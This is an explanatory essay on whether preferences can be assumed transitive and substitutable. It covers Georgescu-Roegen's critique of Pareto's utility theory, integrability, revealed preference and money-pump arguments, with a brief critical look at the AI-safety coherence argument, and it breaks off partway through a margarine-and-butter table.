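# Can preferences be assumed transitive and substitutable? Georgescu-Roegen's critique of Pareto and the money-pump argument for coherence

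## Preferences, utility and the axioms in dispute

Economists and decision theorists describe an agent, such as a shopper, a firm or a machine, by its preferences, meaning how it ranks its options. Most formal work in both fields assumes that these rankings meet certain conditions. For instance, someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa should also rank tea above cocoa, and enough of one good should always make up for the loss of another. Such assumptions let a theorist represent a whole pattern of choice with a single utility function, which may not exist without them.

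In his *Manuale* of 1906, the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) gave up the older idea that pleasure is a measurable quantity and based the theory of the consumer on a person's choices between bundles of goods. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen (1906–1994), a Romanian mathematician and statistician who became an economist at Harvard in the mid-1930s, showed that Pareto's theory needed assumptions that Pareto had not justified. Most readers now know Georgescu-Roegen for *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971), a book about natural resources, but his early papers were about choice.

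### Preference, indifference and preference gaps

The basic relation is "at least as preferred as". *Money-Pump Arguments*, a long philosophical defence of the standard axioms, defines three further relations from it:

- **Strict preference:** the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and does not rank B at least as high as A.
- **Indifference:** the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A.
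- **Preference gap:** the agent ranks neither option at least as high as the other.

A single choice cannot distinguish indifference from a preference gap, since a person who has to take either an apple or an orange will take one of them in both cases. The difference appears when one option improves slightly. If the person is indifferent, adding a penny to the apple makes them prefer it to the orange. If there is a gap, the apple with a penny is better than the plain apple but still neither better nor worse than the orange. *Money-Pump Arguments* includes this insensitivity to small improvements in its definition of a gap. Without this condition, one could relabel every indifference as a gap without changing the agent's behaviour.

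**Completeness** requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The person stuck between the apple and the orange violates it. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, so an agent can have complete preferences without having compared every pair of things in the world. Similarly, a pocket calculator finds the sum of two numbers when someone enters them, without having every sum stored. On this account, an agent's preferences are incomplete only if some comparison, once made, would yield no ranking.

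**Transitivity** requires that an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A coffee drinker with a sweet tooth can violate this condition if she cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. If she cares only about taste, she is indifferent between one lump and two and between two and three, but she prefers three to one. Her preferences are not transitive, because transitivity would require her to rank one lump at least as high as three.

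Now suppose she also wants to cut down on sugar, so she takes the smaller amount whenever she cannot taste the difference. She then prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one. These cyclic preferences violate **acyclicity**, the condition that no chain of strict preferences, however long, leads back to its starting point.

Transitivity implies acyclicity. If an agent with transitive preferences strictly prefers each option in a chain to the next, the agent ranks the first option at least as high as the last, and so cannot strictly prefer the last to the first. Acyclicity does not imply transitivity, because the drinker who cares only about taste has intransitive preferences that contain no cycle. A defender of transitivity therefore needs further premises beyond an argument against cycles.

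It can also be unclear which condition a person has broken. Suppose someone can choose between a free trip to Austin, a free trip to Boston, and the same Boston trip for one dollar. She prefers the free Boston trip to the one-dollar Boston trip, but may feel that the dollar makes no difference to how either compares with Austin. If she is indifferent between Austin and each Boston trip, she violates transitivity. If she instead has a preference gap between Austin and each Boston trip, she violates completeness but not transitivity.

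### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. The utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers matters. Pareto called such a function an ophelimity index, from a word he had coined to avoid the everyday associations of "utility". The encyclopedia article *Utility* compares ordinal utility to the Mohs scale of hardness, on which talc is 1 and diamond is 10. Any other ten increasing numbers would rank the minerals equally well, so the scale doesn't imply that diamond is ten times as hard as talc.

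Suppose a person's ranking of bundles of bread and wine follows the product of the two quantities. Three loaves with two bottles score 6, four loaves with one bottle score 4, and two loaves with one bottle score 2. Squaring the scores gives 36, 16 and 4. The order is the same, so the squares are an equally good ordinal utility function. But the steps between neighbouring bundles, which were both 2, are now 20 and 12, so the size of a step carries no information about the person.

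Cardinal utility carries more information than ordinal utility. Length is cardinal in a full sense, since one plank can be twice as long as another whatever the unit. Temperature is cardinal in a weaker sense. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but they agree on whether one rise in temperature is twice as large as another. When modern economists speak of cardinal utility, they usually mean this weaker sense, in which one may replace a function *u* only by *au* + *b*, with *a* positive.

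Nineteenth-century writers wanted more than a ranking. William Stanley Jevons and others held that each further unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, which makes sense only if one can compare the sizes of the additions. Francis Edgeworth even believed that a "hedonimeter" could measure pleasure. Pareto saw that the theory of demand needs neither measurements of pleasure nor comparisons of size. What a consumer buys at given prices depends on how she ranks the bundles she can afford, and an ordinal function represents only the ranking.

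Even an ordinal function is too much for some preferences. Suppose that an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A utility function *u* would have to satisfy

*u*(A) > *u*(B), *u*(B) > *u*(C) and *u*(C) > *u*(A).

If *u*(A) > *u*(B) and *u*(B) > *u*(C), then *u*(A) > *u*(C), which contradicts *u*(C) > *u*(A). For example, if A gets 3 and B gets 2, C needs a number that is both below 2 and above 3. No utility function fits the coffee drinker who cares only about taste either, because one, two and three lumps would all need the same number, yet three lumps would need a higher number than one. A single function also cannot represent a preference gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, whereas a gap is neither indifference nor preference.

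If the number of options is finite, completeness and transitivity guarantee a utility function. Each option's utility can be the number of options on the list that it ranks at least as high as. But when bundles of goods vary continuously, lexicographic preferences, such as ranking by health first and using money only to break ties, can be complete and transitive even though no utility function represents them. In such cases a further assumption is needed, and Georgescu-Roegen's second complaint against Pareto was about that assumption.

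### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the options have been sure things. Real choices mostly have uncertain results, and decision theorists model them as lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences over lotteries which is still the foundation of the subject. In its now standard form it has four axioms:

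- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then among lotteries that give both A and C some chance, some are better than B and some are worse.

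*Money-Pump Arguments* gives an example of someone who violates independence. She prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million because she does not want to risk ending up with nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because then she might end up with nothing either way. Each option in the second pair is a two-thirds chance of the corresponding option in the first pair and a one-third chance of nothing, so adding the same chance of nothing to both options has reversed her ranking.

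The same book gives an example in which continuity fails. A person prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death for a second bar. No lottery between two bars and death is therefore better for him than one bar, which violates continuity.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences over lotteries with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent ranks lottery X at least as high as lottery Y exactly when

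Σ *P*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *P*<sub>Y</sub>(*o*) *u*(*o*),

where *P*<sub>X</sub>(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* in lottery X and the sum runs over all outcomes. Each side is an expected utility: the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The converse holds too, since anyone who ranks lotteries in this way satisfies the axioms. And the function is cardinal in the thermometer sense, fixed except for its zero and its unit.

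To build part of such a utility function, we can assign $0 the utility 0 and $1,000 the utility 1. The utility of $400 is then the chance of winning $1,000, with nothing otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as $400 for certain. If that chance is 70 per cent, the utility of $400 is 0.7. The agent will therefore take $400 over an even chance of $1,000, which has an expected utility of only 0.5. These utilities represent how the agent trades outcomes against risk, and need not measure how much pleasure $400 would bring. The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything.

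The theorem also gives no one a reason to satisfy the axioms, because it shows only that *if* preferences satisfy them, expected utility represents those preferences. A person who violates independence has not made a mathematical mistake. *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that the four axioms entail expected utility theory, but its main task is to show that rationality requires the axioms, which takes a separate argument for each. For continuity, it offers only what it calls "almost a money-pump argument".

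*Utility* raises a different doubt. Paul Samuelson, who did much to build modern utility theory, admitted that he could not construct a cardinal scale for his own utility. The article concludes that something must be wrong with a theory that implies he should be able to. His admission is fair evidence that the axioms do not describe him, but it does not refute the theorem.

### Two things called substitutability

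The word "substitution" turns up in two places in this literature, with unrelated meanings.

Georgescu-Roegen's concern was the substitution of one good for another. Removing a loaf from a bundle of bread and wine makes the bundle worse, but adding a great deal of wine may then make it better than the original. The assumption is that some amount of wine in between would exactly make up for the lost loaf, leaving a bundle as good as the original. Georgescu-Roegen named this assumption the indifference postulate, and *Utility* describes it as "perfect substitutability in choice".

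Some authors call independence the "substitution axiom" because it lets one replace a lottery inside a larger lottery with another that the agent ranks equally. This does not involve substituting one good for another, and the only prize may be money. To avoid confusion, it is best to use "substitutability" only for goods and "independence" only for lotteries.

An agent can satisfy either condition and violate the other. Someone who trades bread for wine smoothly at every point may still have the preferences over $1 million and $3 million that violate independence. A hospital planner who ranks risky policies by the expected number of lives saved, and uses expected cost only to break ties, satisfies independence, but for her no amount of money saved makes up for even the smallest loss in expected lives. She violates continuity. Say one policy saves a life and two others save none, one of them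 cheap and the other expensive. She prefers any mixture of the life-saving policy and the expensive one to the cheap one, however small the chance of saving the life.

Continuity is thus closer to Georgescu-Roegen's postulate. *Utility* makes a similar connection. Samuelson had suspected that independence was the weak point in the cardinal theory of choice under risk. *Utility* instead places the weakness in the assumption that every gamble is exactly as good as some certain bundle, arguing that this extends the indifference postulate from goods to risks. If that diagnosis is right, anyone who doubts that wine can always replace bread should also doubt that a sure thing can always replace a gamble.

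### Three questions about the axioms

The dispute over these axioms involves three separate questions: whether people satisfy them, whether rationality requires people to satisfy them, and whether a capable artificial agent will satisfy them. Writers often present an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another.

Whether people satisfy the axioms is a question for experiments and market data. Yet according to *Utility*, transitivity is usually justified in Pareto's theory as representing the "rationality" of the individual's choice. This is an odd defence, because the theory is meant to explain what consumers buy, whether or not they are rational. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that rationality does not require an axiom because many people violate it. *Money-Pump Arguments* grants that many people have preferences that conflict with independence,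 but argues that those preferences are irrational. The number of people who violate an axiom does not refute that position, though it may be a reason to look harder at the arguments for it.

The question about artificial agents calls for a forecast. In what is called the coherence argument, some writers on AI safety claim that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, meaning courses of action they rank below another that was available throughout, and will therefore behave as expected utility maximisers. The argument borrows from the money pump, a series of choices in which an agent, acting on its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. But the philosophical version of the money-pump argument was never meant to predict behaviour. *Money-Pump Arguments* requires only that the exploiting situation be possible, however unlikely, and expressly does not claim that cyclic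 preferences tend to have bad effects. Likelihood matters a great deal for a forecast, because training or competition can be expected to remove an inconsistency only if it leaves the agent worse off in situations that actually arise. An engineer, however, could write a utility function directly into a machine, which would then satisfy the axioms whether or not rationality requires them.

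## Pareto's construction of utility from choices and the problem of transitivity

Pareto had two methods of building an ophelimity index without measuring pleasure. He could ask a person to choose between bundles two at a time, or he could observe what she bought at different prices and infer her preferences. Georgescu-Roegen showed that both methods fail unless the person's preferences are transitive, which Pareto had not assumed.

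### Asking for choices and reading the market

In the choice method, an economist offers a person two bundles at a time. Pareto assumed that she either always takes the same one or does not mind which she gets. With enough answers, he thought, one could draw her indifference curves, which join bundles she finds equally good. Numbering the curves in order of preference would give an ophelimity index. Edgeworth, who invented these curves, deduced them from a utility he took to be measurable. In a note translated in *Pareto's Contribution to Utility Theory*, Pareto instead treats the curves as factual data and deduces from them everything he needs for a theory of equilibrium.

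But each answer concerns only one pair, so her answers could form a cycle, which no index can represent. *Utility*, Georgescu-Roegen's 1968 encyclopedia article, therefore adds transitivity to Pareto's theory as a separate postulate, along with the indifference postulate.

The market method starts from prices and purchases. Suppose a loaf costs $2, a bottle of wine costs $4, and a shopper buys some of each. At the margin she must value a bottle at exactly two loaves, because if it were worth three loaves to her, she would have bought more wine and less bread. Her purchase shows how she trades bread against wine at the bundle she bought. At other prices and incomes, she buys other bundles, which show her trade-offs there.

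Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … φ<sub>n</sub> be the marginal values of the goods, meaning how much she values a little more of each, given what she already has. A small change in her bundle is neither a gain nor a loss when

φ<sub>1</sub>*dx*<sub>1</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub>*dx*<sub>2</sub> + … + φ<sub>n</sub>*dx*<sub>n</sub> = 0.

This equation gives a short line segment at every point of a diagram when there are two goods, and a small flat tile at every point in space when there are three. Integrating the equation means joining the segments into curves or the tiles into surfaces. The Italian engineer Giovanni Antonelli worked on this problem in 1886, and his work helped inspire Pareto's.

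When there are only two goods and the trade-offs vary smoothly, the segments always join up. Suppose a woman with *x* loaves of bread and *y* bottles of wine has a marginal value of 2*y* for bread and *x* for wine. If she goes from one of each to two of each by adding the bread first, her gains add up to 2 + 2 = 4. If she adds the wine first, they add up to 1 + 4 = 5. Because the sum depends on the route, it cannot serve as a utility. But we can infer only the ratio of the marginal values from prices, so we may multiply both by *x*. The gains then add up to 7 by either route, and *x*²*y*, which rises from 1 to 8, is an ophelimity index for her trade-offs.

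The same distinction may clear Pareto of one alleged mistake. In articles of 1892–93 he required, for two goods, that the marginal utilities be derivatives of a single function, as 2*xy* and *x*² are and 2*y* and *x* are not. The economists George Stigler and John Chipman objected that two goods need no such condition. Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, replies that Pareto still believed then in measurable marginal utility, and that for someone who takes the measurements seriously, the bread-first and wine-first totals must agree. Later in the same series, when he turned to ordinal utility, Pareto correctly said that two goods need no condition. Suda's reading is convincing, but it does not excuse Pareto's later claims about three or more goods.

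### Volterra's objection

In the *Manuale* of 1906, Pareto asserted that the equation can always be integrated, whatever the number of goods. The mathematician Vito Volterra reviewed the book favourably that year but pointed out that with three or more goods this is generally false. For amounts *x*, *y* and *z* of three goods, the tiles join into surfaces only if

φ<sub>1</sub>(∂φ<sub>2</sub>/∂*z* − ∂φ<sub>3</sub>/∂*y*) + φ<sub>2</sub>(∂φ<sub>3</sub>/∂*x* − ∂φ<sub>1</sub>/∂*z*) + φ<sub>3</sub>(∂φ<sub>1</sub>/∂*y* − ∂φ<sub>2</sub>/∂*x*) = 0

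at every bundle. Economists call this the integrability condition. According to Suda, Antonelli had already stated such a condition clearly in 1886.

Suppose the condition fails for bread, wine and cheese. A consumer could then make a series of tiny exchanges, each of which she considers exactly fair, and end up with her original amounts of bread and wine but more cheese. Her first and last bundles cannot lie on the same indifference surface, because she prefers the one with more cheese.

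Pareto replied within months and expanded his reply in the French edition of 1909. He argued that a person's pleasure can depend on the order in which she consumes things. For example, she may enjoy a meal less if she eats the pudding before the soup. The index would then depend on the path from one position to another, and one should not expect the trade-offs to integrate.

This is a reasonable point about meals, but it does not answer Volterra, because Pareto admitted that a bundle in his theory is a set of quantities a person possesses. A person who possesses both soup and pudding can eat them in any order. The publisher's description of the critical edition of Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy* calls his treatment of path dependence "technically flawed but nonetheless insightful", which seems fair.

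The exchange left economists puzzled about why market data should yield an index when there are two goods but not when there are three. Some regarded the failure of integration as a serious threat to the theory, and others dismissed the problem as illusory.

### The bird and the worm

Georgescu-Roegen thought Pareto was the greatest mathematical economist but had little respect for his mathematics. His first paper in the field, in 1935, was about one of Pareto's mistakes. Georgescu-Roegen (1936) argued in *The Pure Theory of Consumers Behavior* that the puzzle came from confusing integral curves with indifference curves.

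In calculus, an integral curve is a line whose direction at each point matches a person's trade-off at that point. An indifference curve is a set of bundles that the person ranks equally. Moving a tiny distance along an integral curve is, to a first approximation, neither a gain nor a loss for the person. But it does not follow that she is indifferent between two distant bundles on the curve, unless one assumes that her rankings carry over from each step to the next. Oliveira and Portella (2017), in *Two faces of the same Georgescu-Roegen*, an essay on the continuity of his thought, identify this as the reason solving the mathematical problem does not solve the economic one.

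Purchases also never reveal indifference directly. A shopper who picks one bundle on her budget line passes over every other bundle on it, even the nearest ones, so moving along the line in either direction makes her worse off. Paul Samuelson later conceded that integral curves could be called indifference curves only "by courtesy".

*Utility* explains the difference with two animals. In Pareto's choice method, a person is like a bird that surveys a large piece of ground from above and dives straight at the spot it likes best. In Georgescu-Roegen's theory of directional choice, a person is more like a worm, which picks a direction from wherever it happens to be and moves along it. He suspected that the worm was the more realistic of the two. His theory has three axioms:

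- **Direction:** at every ordinary bundle, a line (or a plane, with three goods) separates the directions that improve matters from those that do not. Moving along the line itself is not an improvement.
- **Saturation:** every direction away from a saturation point, where the person has all she wants, is a change for the worse.
- **Convexity:** if moving along the dividing line from a bundle is not an improvement at first, continuing in the same direction is not an improvement later.

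One bundle is directionally preferred to another if there is a route from the second to the first on which every step is an improvement. The axioms do not make this relation transitive in the way an index requires, even with only two goods. The integral curves may be closed loops around the saturation point, like ordinary indifference curves, but they may also spiral into it.

For example, suppose a man's saturation point is ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of wine. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of loaves and bottles he has above ten, with negative numbers if he has fewer. Let his marginal value be *b* − *a* for bread and −*a* − *b* for wine. These values satisfy all three axioms. With eleven loaves and ten bottles, both marginal values are −1, so he gains by moving in a straight line to ten loaves and nine bottles. From there he gains by moving, again in straight lines, to nine loaves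 and ten bottles, then to ten and eleven, and then back to eleven and ten. On each leg, the rate of gain falls steadily from 2 at the start to zero at the end. No ophelimity index can fit these values, because it would have to rise on every leg and still return to its starting value.

Volterra's objection does not apply to this case, since the trade-offs can be integrated into spirals. Even with two goods, therefore, integrability is not enough for a utility index, and transitivity is also needed. Georgescu-Roegen concluded that the whole issue of integrability is "without any meaning outside the transitivity condition".

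Oliveira and Portella read the worm as a consumer whose preferences change with her experiences along the way. Georgescu-Roegen was interested in such changes, but the spiral does not depend on them. The man's tastes never change, and his marginal values at each bundle are the same however he reached it.

It is less clear that the man has cyclic preferences. A worm that judges only its next step does not compare distant bundles. Its route is a cycle of preferences only if a chain of small improvements amounts to a preference for the last bundle over the first. *Utility* concludes more cautiously that such bundles may not be comparable, but there is no utility index in either case.

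The example is weak in practice because it relies on bundles with too much of something. A shopper who can afford more than ten loaves and ten bottles will stop at the saturation point and keep the rest of her money. Samuelson proved in 1948 that if consumers always spend their whole budget, the integral curves for two goods separate better bundles from worse ones, just as indifference curves would. With three goods, however, cycles can arise even if the consumer always wants more of everything.

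### A cycle with three goods

Suppose that a woman has *x* loaves, *y* bottles and *z* cheeses, and that her marginal values for the three goods are (*y*, *z*, *x*). More wine makes her value bread more, more cheese makes her value wine more, and more bread makes her value cheese more. All three values are positive whenever she has some of each good. Substituting φ<sub>1</sub> = *y*, φ<sub>2</sub> = *z* and φ<sub>3</sub> = *x* into the integrability condition gives

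*y*(1 − 0) + *z*(1 − 0) + *x*(1 − 0) = *x* + *y* + *z*,

which is never zero for positive amounts. Her trade-offs fail the test everywhere.

Now take three bundles of bread, wine and cheese: A = (1.5, 1, 0.5), B = (1, 0.5, 1.5) and C = (0.5, 1.5, 1). To go from A to B she gives up half a loaf and half a bottle and receives one cheese. At A her marginal values are 1, 0.5 and 1.5, so she gains at the rate of

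−0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 0.75.

When she has gone a fraction *t* of the way, the rate is 0.75(1 − *t*), which stays positive until it reaches zero at B. The rates are the same on the legs from B to C and from C back to A, with the goods changing places. She therefore improves her position throughout the circuit but ends with the bundle she started with.

The zeros at the corners come from using straight legs. If she follows the circle through A, B and C, whose centre is (1, 1, 1), her rate of gain is constant at about 0.61 per unit of distance. Rescaling her marginal values, as in the bread and wine example, does not help either, because a positive multiplier changes the size of a gain but not its sign.

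Her trade-offs are otherwise well behaved. A step (*dx*, *dy*, *dz*) changes her marginal values by (*dy*, *dz*, *dx*), so the gain from continuing in the same direction changes in proportion to

*dx* *dy* + *dy* *dz* + *dz* *dx*.

Convexity requires this to be negative for every step that is neither a gain nor a loss at the start. This condition holds wherever *x*² + *y*² + *z*² is less than 2(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*). On the circle the first expression is 3.5 and the second is 5.5, and the gap is wider inside the circle, so the condition holds throughout the region she crosses. It fails for lopsided bundles, such as ten loaves with one bottle and one cheese, so these marginal values make sense only for fairly balanced bundles.

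If each good is priced at $1, A, B and C all cost $3. With $3 to spend, she buys one of each, because her marginal values for the three goods are then equal, as are their prices. Every step along the straight line from A, B or C to (1, 1, 1) is an improvement. Among bundles that cost $3, the integral curves spiral round (1, 1, 1), as they do round the saturation point in the example with two goods. *Utility* makes this point in general terms: the best affordable bundle is a saturation point relative to the budget. The article concludes that a theory of demand does not even require the consumer to be able to compare every pair of bundles.

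### The weak and strong axioms of revealed preference

In 1938 Samuelson proposed a theory of demand meant to do without utility. If a consumer buys one bundle when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she prefers the one she bought. His only substantive assumption, now known as the **weak axiom of revealed preference**, is that if one bundle is revealed preferred to another, the other is never revealed preferred to it. From this he derived the same convexity condition as in directional choice. *Utility* therefore treats revealed preference as a version of directional choice for purchases of finite size, with the added assumption that consumers spend their whole budget.

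The weak axiom rules out contradictions between two bundles but allows longer cycles. The woman in the example buys each of A, B and C when the prices match her marginal values there and she has $2.75 to spend:

| Prices of bread, wine, cheese | She buys | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $0.50, $1.50 | A | $2.75 | $3.50 | $2.75 |
| $0.50, $1.50, $1 | B | $2.75 | $2.75 | $3.50 |
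| $1.50, $1, $0.50 | C | $3.50 | $2.75 | $2.75 |

She can afford A when she buys B, B when she buys C, and C when she buys A, so her revealed preferences form a cycle. But no pair of choices violates the weak axiom, because she can't afford B when she buys A, C when she buys B, or A when she buys C.

The **strong axiom of revealed preference** excludes such cycles. If purchases reveal that bundle A is preferred to B, B to C, and so on through to Z, then Z is never revealed preferred to A. The French mathematician Jean Ville stated the axiom in 1946 and showed that it leads to a preference map equivalent to that of the choice method. The economist Hendrik Houthakker independently reached the same result in 1950. François Gardes and Pierre Garrouste, in *Agreement on Demand*, a 2006 collection on the history of consumer theory, consider Ville's contribution underappreciated.

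The strong axiom therefore assumes what Georgescu-Roegen said was missing, without giving any reason why a consumer's purchases should be free of cycles. In *Utility* he summarised the axiom as the condition that one cannot leave a bundle and return to it by always moving in a preferred direction. He added that Pareto had not been a fool after all to connect integrability with the path between two bundles.

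Kenneth Arrow proved that the weak axiom implies transitivity if the consumer chooses from every finite set of options. Suppose that a person prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, and must choose from all three. If she takes A, she reveals a preference for A over B, although she takes B when offered only those two. This violates the axiom, as would taking B or C. A shopper with a budget never faces a set of just three bundles, because she can also buy everything in between, which is why the purchases in the table can satisfy the weak axiom. Applying Arrow's result therefore requires experiments like those in Pareto's choice method rather than market data.

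In their obituary article *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, 1906–1994*, Maneschi and Zamagni find a deeper dilemma in his work. Economists wanted to test integrability to learn whether consumers behave as if they were maximising utility, but to make integrability meaningful they had to add conditions that no one could test. Maneschi and Zamagni infer that he showed the standard theory of the consumer to be empirically unacceptable.

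That goes too far, because the three purchases in the table would refute the strong axiom for a consumer whose tastes had stayed the same. Sydney Afriat later proved that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function exactly when it satisfies a slightly weaker version of the axiom. But a list that passes is weaker evidence than one that fails, since further purchases might complete a cycle. When a list fails, one can always say that the consumer's tastes changed between purchases, so the theory is testable only together with the assumption that tastes are stable.

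The historian of economics Wade Hands makes a different complaint, that Samuelson's approach in 1950 did not solve the original problem of integrability and "just changed the question". Before 1950, as Oliveira and Portella report from his work, "integrability" covered many worries, including the order of consumption, dependence on the path, and whether people have stable and well-ordered preferences at all. Georgescu-Roegen belonged to this wider debate, and he also doubted that people perceive differences sharply enough for their choices to be transitive. Samuelson took demand functions themselves as the observed facts, and economists went on to ask which mathematical restrictions a demand function must satisfy to come from a utility function.

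He is right that the later theorems do not answer Georgescu-Roegen. They state precisely what would have to be true of a person's demand, but not whether it is true. Still, the new question had the advantage that data could help answer it.

The data must come from individuals, however. Hands (2012), in *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes*, traces how Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu extended the question to the total demand of a market. Their theorems imply that even if every consumer maximises a utility function, total demand has to satisfy very few restrictions. A cycle in total purchases would therefore not show that any consumer has intransitive preferences.

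### Demand theory without transitivity

By the 1950s, several economists were trying to build theories of demand without an ordering of bundles. *Utility* cites P. K. Newman and R. C. Read's 1958 warning that some of these models had implicitly reintroduced the ordering. In the 1970s, mathematical economists showed that a theory of demand does not need one.

Sonnenschein proved in 1971 that, even if a consumer's preferences are not transitive, every ordinary budget contains a bundle to which she prefers nothing else she can afford. He assumed that her preferences are continuous, so that tiny changes to two bundles do not reverse a strict preference between them, and that she also prefers any mixture of bundles she prefers to a given bundle.

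The example of the woman with bread, wine and cheese shows why mixtures matter. If A, B and C are her only options, she has no best choice, because for each one there is another she prefers. If she can also have any mixture of the three, she can take one third of each, which gives her (1, 1, 1). She prefers this bundle to A, B and C, even though her preferences among those three are still cyclic.

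Shafer (1974), in *The Nontransitive Consumer*, showed that a continuous numerical function can represent a certain class of nontransitive preferences, and that one can still find the consumer's demand by solving a constrained maximization problem. The function compares two bundles, whereas a utility function gives each bundle its own score. It is positive if the consumer prefers the first bundle, negative if she prefers the second, and zero if she is indifferent.

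In the example, one such function is the total gain along the straight line from the second bundle to the first. It gives 0.375 for B against A, for C against B, and for A against C. These values cannot be differences between scores assigned to each bundle, because such differences must add up to zero around a closed loop. But the function gives 0.125 for (1, 1, 1) against each of the three, and a negative value for every other bundle costing $3 against (1, 1, 1). The maximisation therefore finds the bundle she would buy at equal prices, even though no utility function represents her preferences.

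In 1974, Andreu Mas-Colell extended the argument from one consumer to a whole economy. He proved that under suitable conditions there are prices at which supply equals demand in every market, even if consumers' preferences are neither transitive nor complete. Pareto had wanted the ophelimity index for his theory of equilibrium, but under these conditions an equilibrium exists without one.

These theorems weaken a common argument for transitivity, that economists need it to explain demand or prices. Cyclic preferences still cause problems, however. An economist could not compare utilities to say whether the woman is better off with A or with C, because no utility function represents her preferences. The theorems also assume that goods can be divided into any quantity. Someone choosing between three jobs or three houses usually cannot take a third of each. If her preferences among them are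 cyclic, she has no best choice and may be willing to pay for every step round the cycle.

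## Whether every good can be substituted for every other

Besides transitivity, Pareto's choice method needs the indifference postulate. Georgescu-Roegen thought this postulate unrealistic, because people put some wants before others.

### The indifference postulate

*Utility* gives the postulate in a simple form. If a person prefers bundle M<sub>1</sub> to M, and M to M<sub>2</sub>, then some bundle N on the straight line between M<sub>1</sub> and M<sub>2</sub> is exactly as good to her as M.

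For example, let M be three loaves and two bottles of wine, M<sub>2</sub> two loaves and two bottles, and M<sub>1</sub> two loaves and ten bottles. Every bundle on the line has two loaves and between two and ten bottles. If she ranks bundles by the product of the two quantities, N is two loaves and three bottles, because N and M both score 6.

The postulate applies only if she prefers M<sub>1</sub> to M, so it does not guarantee that some amount of wine will make up for the lost loaf. If her preferences are also complete and transitive, and she always prefers more to less, they form Pareto's map, in which each bundle lies on a curve of equally good bundles and no two curves cross.

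Georgescu-Roegen listed the assumption as Postulate A in his 1936 paper. In *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen about himself* (1992), he recalls that critics immediately called it "totally superfluous" and asked how anyone could move from nonpreference to preference without passing through indifference. *Utility* replies that, by the same argument, there should be an intermediate state between preference and indifference, and so on. He says many later writers tacitly adopted the postulate, although Mayumi (2009), in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*, notes that standard economics never absorbed his work on consumer choice.

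The critics' argument works only if preference varies continuously, which is the point in dispute. Many things do vary continuously. A thermometer, for example, cannot rise from −5 to 5 degrees without passing zero. But if we go up through the positive fractions, we pass from those whose square is below 2 to those whose square is above 2, and no fraction has a square of exactly 2. In the same way, the bundles on a line may all be either worse than M or better than M.

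The postulate is therefore a factual assumption, but Georgescu-Roegen thought no experiment on behaviour could confirm or refute it. He compared the attempt to proving at a workbench that a number is irrational. Suppose a person prefers M to two loaves and 2.99 bottles, but prefers two loaves and 3.01 bottles to M. There may or may not be a number of bottles in between at which the person is indifferent, and a finer measurement would only narrow the interval.

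He is right about exact matches, but an experiment can test whether a person will give up a little of one good for a lot of another. If she refuses to trade one loaf of bread for a thousand bottles of wine, she does not substitute wine for bread in any range that matters.

### The hierarchy of wants

Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, proposed an alternative that starts from wants. The idea was an old one. Carl Menger, one of the founders of utility theory, described an isolated farmer who uses a poor harvest to keep his family alive. If the harvest is better, he also sets aside seed, then fodder for his animals, then mash for drinks, and finally food for his pet parrot. *Utility* describes this hierarchy with three principles:

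- **Subordination:** a higher want appears only once the person has satisfied the lower ones.
- **Growth:** there is always a next want, so the number of wants has no end.
- **Irreducibility:** satisfying one want cannot make up for leaving another unsatisfied. No amount of food saves someone who is dying of thirst.

Necessities come first, and everyone ranks them in the same order: water, food, rest and shelter. Conveniences come next, and people in the same culture rank them in the same way. Luxuries come last, and their ranking depends on personal taste, so one person may prefer a film camera to a fishing rod while another prefers the rod.

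Georgescu-Roegen used this hierarchy to argue against economists who deny that we can compare one person's utility with another's. Since everyone needs food before a holiday, he thought it made objective economic sense to tax people who spend their summers at luxurious resorts to help the starving. But he saw no objective justification for taxing motorboat owners to buy hunting equipment for others.

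Irreducibility does not by itself refute the indifference postulate. Suppose a woman ranks her supplies by multiplying litres of water by kilos of food. Supplies without water score zero, however much food they include. But she is indifferent between three litres of water with two kilos of food and two litres of water with three kilos of food. Extra food can therefore make up for losing some of her water, but not all of it. A person violates the postulate only if she gives one want strict priority over another even when only a little of each is at stake.

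### Margarine and butter

Georgescu-Roegen's main example has this feature. An imaginary person lives on margarine and butter and has three wants: food, taste and company, in that order. She prefers the taste of butter. If she needs 2,000 calories a day, she compares two bundles as follows:

1. She takes the one with more calories, ignoring any above 2,000.
2. If they are equal on that count, she takes the one with more butter.
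3. If they also have the same amount of butter, she takes the one with more calories in total, because she can serve the surplus to guests.

The table lists seven bundles from worst to best, with all quantities in calories.

| Bundle | Margarine | Butter | Total | Why she prefers it to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 600 | 1,800 | |
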